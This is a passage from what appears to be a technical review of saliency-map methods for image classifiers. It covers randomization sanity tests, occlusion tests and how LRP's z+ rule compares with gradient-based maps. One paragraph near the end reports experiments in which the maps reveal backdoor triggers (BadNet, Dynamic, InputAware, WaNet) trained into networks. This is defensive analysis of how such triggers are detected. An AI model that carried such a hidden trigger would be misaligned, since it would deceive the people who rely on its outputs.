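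The step from activations to maps relies on a property proven for gradient × input, Shapley values (which average an input's effect over all possible subsets of the other inputs) and LRP's alpha-beta rule. If two inputs feed only the same neuron and both contribute positively, the one that contributes more gets at least as much relevance. So large activations tend to dominate the map even when the later layers have random weights, and the map preserves their locations.

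This argument persuasively explains why a perfect score in the randomization test is neither possible nor desirable. It doesn't explain why some methods do better on the test than others, because the theorem is about the forward pass and holds equally for all of them. Gradient × input has the property that links activations to relevance, yet its maps change under randomization, while the z+ rule's maps barely do. The difference comes from the signs. After randomization, both rules still assign large values to strongly active neurons, but under gradient × input the signs are random and the values partly cancel on the way back to the input, while under the z+ rule they add up.

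Guided backpropagation isn't on the list of methods with this property because its signal contains no factor for the activation. The alignment account explains why large activations come to dominate its map as well. After a few layers, a guided signal acquires a component along the activations, as the table of similarities shows.

Binder and colleagues also randomized one convolution in the last block of a residual network, ResNet-34, and found that the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated. The LRP map hardly changed, because most of the relevance passed through the connection around the randomized layer. A map should stay the same when the network's output stays nearly the same. But this argument applies to randomizing a single layer. Top-down randomization replaces the last dense layer first, and after that the logit for "tench" no longer measures the evidence for a tench.

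They accept the premise of the original test, that changing the model's parameters and behaviour should change the explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods. They also suggest randomizing from the bottom up, which would remove the strong activations that their theorem assumes. For the z+ rule on VGG-16, the yes-or-no check is enough to expose the problem, since the rule's maps for two classes are practically identical.

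### Tests between the accounts

Zheng and colleagues present their account as better than both of its rivals. Their evidence against the rank-one theorem is their weight-removal test on VGG-16, in which the maps lost far more content than under randomization.

The deletion breaks the theorem's conditions, though, so the test doesn't contradict it. The theorem excludes orthogonal and zero columns. Each neuron in the first dense layer keeps only 63 weights, of which about half are positive. If each neuron keeps a different random set, only about one pair of neurons in 25 shares a positive input, so most pairs of columns are orthogonal. If they all keep the same set, relevance can enter the convolutional layers at only 63 places. In both cases, some neurons may have no positive contribution, which gives a zero column.

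The deletion undermines the alignment account just as much, because weight vectors that are almost entirely zero don't point in every direction equally often. Both accounts depend on many neurons mixing their signals, and under both the map can change when the mixing stops.

Zheng and colleagues argue against Binder and colleagues by comparing the largest 10% of activations with the smallest 10%. The alignment account itself predicts a large difference between these groups. In a random layer, a filter's activation is proportional to its component along the patch. This component averages 2.06 standard deviations for the most active tenth of the active filters and 0.06 for the least active tenth. If each group contains as many filters as the patch has numbers, the sum of the most active filters has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the patch, while the sum of the least active has only 0.06.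 With far more filters, both sums would eventually recover the patch.

Large activations therefore matter most under both accounts, so comparing them with small ones can distinguish the accounts only if the layer is wide enough for the weak filters' tilt to show. The comparison is even less informative under the z+ rule, because relevance contains the activation as a factor and the largest activations receive most of the relevance by construction.

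Zheng and colleagues found much weaker alignment with the input in the pretrained VGG-16 than in the random one, yet the pretrained network's maps are still nearly the same for every class. Alignment with the input therefore does not make maps class-insensitive. The maps for different classes only need to converge on a common direction, whether or not it resembles the photograph. The rank-one theorem explains why they converge under the z+ rule but doesn't determine the direction. The alignment account describes the direction, and it also offers a reason for guided backpropagation's maps to converge, since they share a component along the activations. Preserved activations explain why randomizing the layers above hardly changes that direction.

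### Why the maps do well when pixels disappear

Binder and colleagues use an occlusion test that takes the 30 regions of an image with the highest average score in the map, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, and replaces them one after another with the same regions from a blurred copy. Blurring keeps the colours but removes the texture, so the altered image looks less artificial than one with random patches. If the map is good, the softmax score of the class should fall quickly. They ran the test on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks, and added another 4,000 ImageNet images and 5,000 images each from COCO and PASCAL VOC. The LRP variants also did better than gradient-based methods on COCO.

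Zheng and colleagues explain such results with the alignment account. Pixels score highly when they feed many active neurons, so blurring them switches off many neurons at once. This worsens the prediction, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

That is also why the test rewards class-insensitive maps. On a photograph with one object, a map that marks the object for every class will find the right pixels for the one class being tested. Images with several objects could expose the problem, but only if the test explains more than one class per image and checks whether perturbing the regions marked for "dog" lowers the dog score more than the cat score. Binder and colleagues explained only the highest predicted label on COCO. The pointing game for crowded scenes does require maps to distinguish between classes, and there the contrastive version of excitation backpropagation clearly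 beat the plain one.

Gradient-based maps may also lose for a reason unrelated to class. A gradient describes tiny changes, and occlusion makes large ones. In the two-pixel network the logit of class 2 is $2x_2$ near the image (2, 1), so gradient × input gives the first pixel nothing. But if we set the first pixel to zero, the first hidden neuron switches off and the logit of class 2 falls from 2 to 1. Removing the second pixel lowers it to 0. The drops are therefore 1 and 2, while gradient × input assigns (0, 2) and the z+ rule (4/3, 2/3). The gradient underrates the first pixel, and the z+ rule gets the order wrong. (The softmax probability of class 2 stays at 0.73 when the first pixel goes, since the other logit falls by 1 as well, so the result also depends on which score the test tracks.)

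Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion is also an imperfect criterion, because it makes images less plausible and the result depends on how the pixels are replaced. The survey *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more basic problem, that there is no ground truth for what a correct map looks like, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as synthetic data with known answers or agreement with human judgement.

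### Maps of the information used

Zheng and colleagues conclude that modified backpropagation shows the key input information the network uses to reach its decision. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* looks at the same behaviour and concludes that the maps show visually salient parts of the input but no longer explain the prediction. The paper reports the same problem in methods such as GradCAM++, which add up the gradients of one chosen layer instead of sending a signal down to the pixels, when they use only positive gradients.

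The two conclusions conflict only if they answer the same question. In the decomposition $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, a map can be faithful to $\phi$ and contain no information about $g$. The two-pixel network uses both pixels, since the logit of class 1 is $x_1 - x_2$, so a map that marks both correctly shows what information the network uses. But the map is misleading as an explanation of why the network scores class 2 above class 1, because raising the first pixel favours class 1.

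Zheng and colleagues' experiments with backdoors show where the first question is useful. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network, so that a certain trigger in the picture changes the prediction. On images that contained a trigger, the maps highlighted it. This is what an inspector needs who doesn't know what the trigger looks like, and it doesn't matter much that the map for another class would have highlighted the same spot. But finding the trigger doesn't show how it affects the prediction. The triggers of two attacks, BadNet and Dynamic, determined the prediction largely on their own, while those of InputAware and WaNet worked only together with the rest of the picture. Zheng and colleagues add that most evaluations of saliency maps with backdoors use variants of BadNet, and so test only the easier kind of trigger.

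The maps do not reliably show even which information the network uses. A strong activation is evidence that a layer detected something, but the layers above may give it a weight of zero. In the z+ chain, such a neuron receives no relevance from its own connection to the logit, yet the shared pattern $c$ in the layers below can still highlight the pixels that feed it. The maps therefore show what the lower layers respond to and pass on. Finding out whether the network's decision depends on a region takes a separate test, such as blurring the region and comparing how far the scores of several classes fall.
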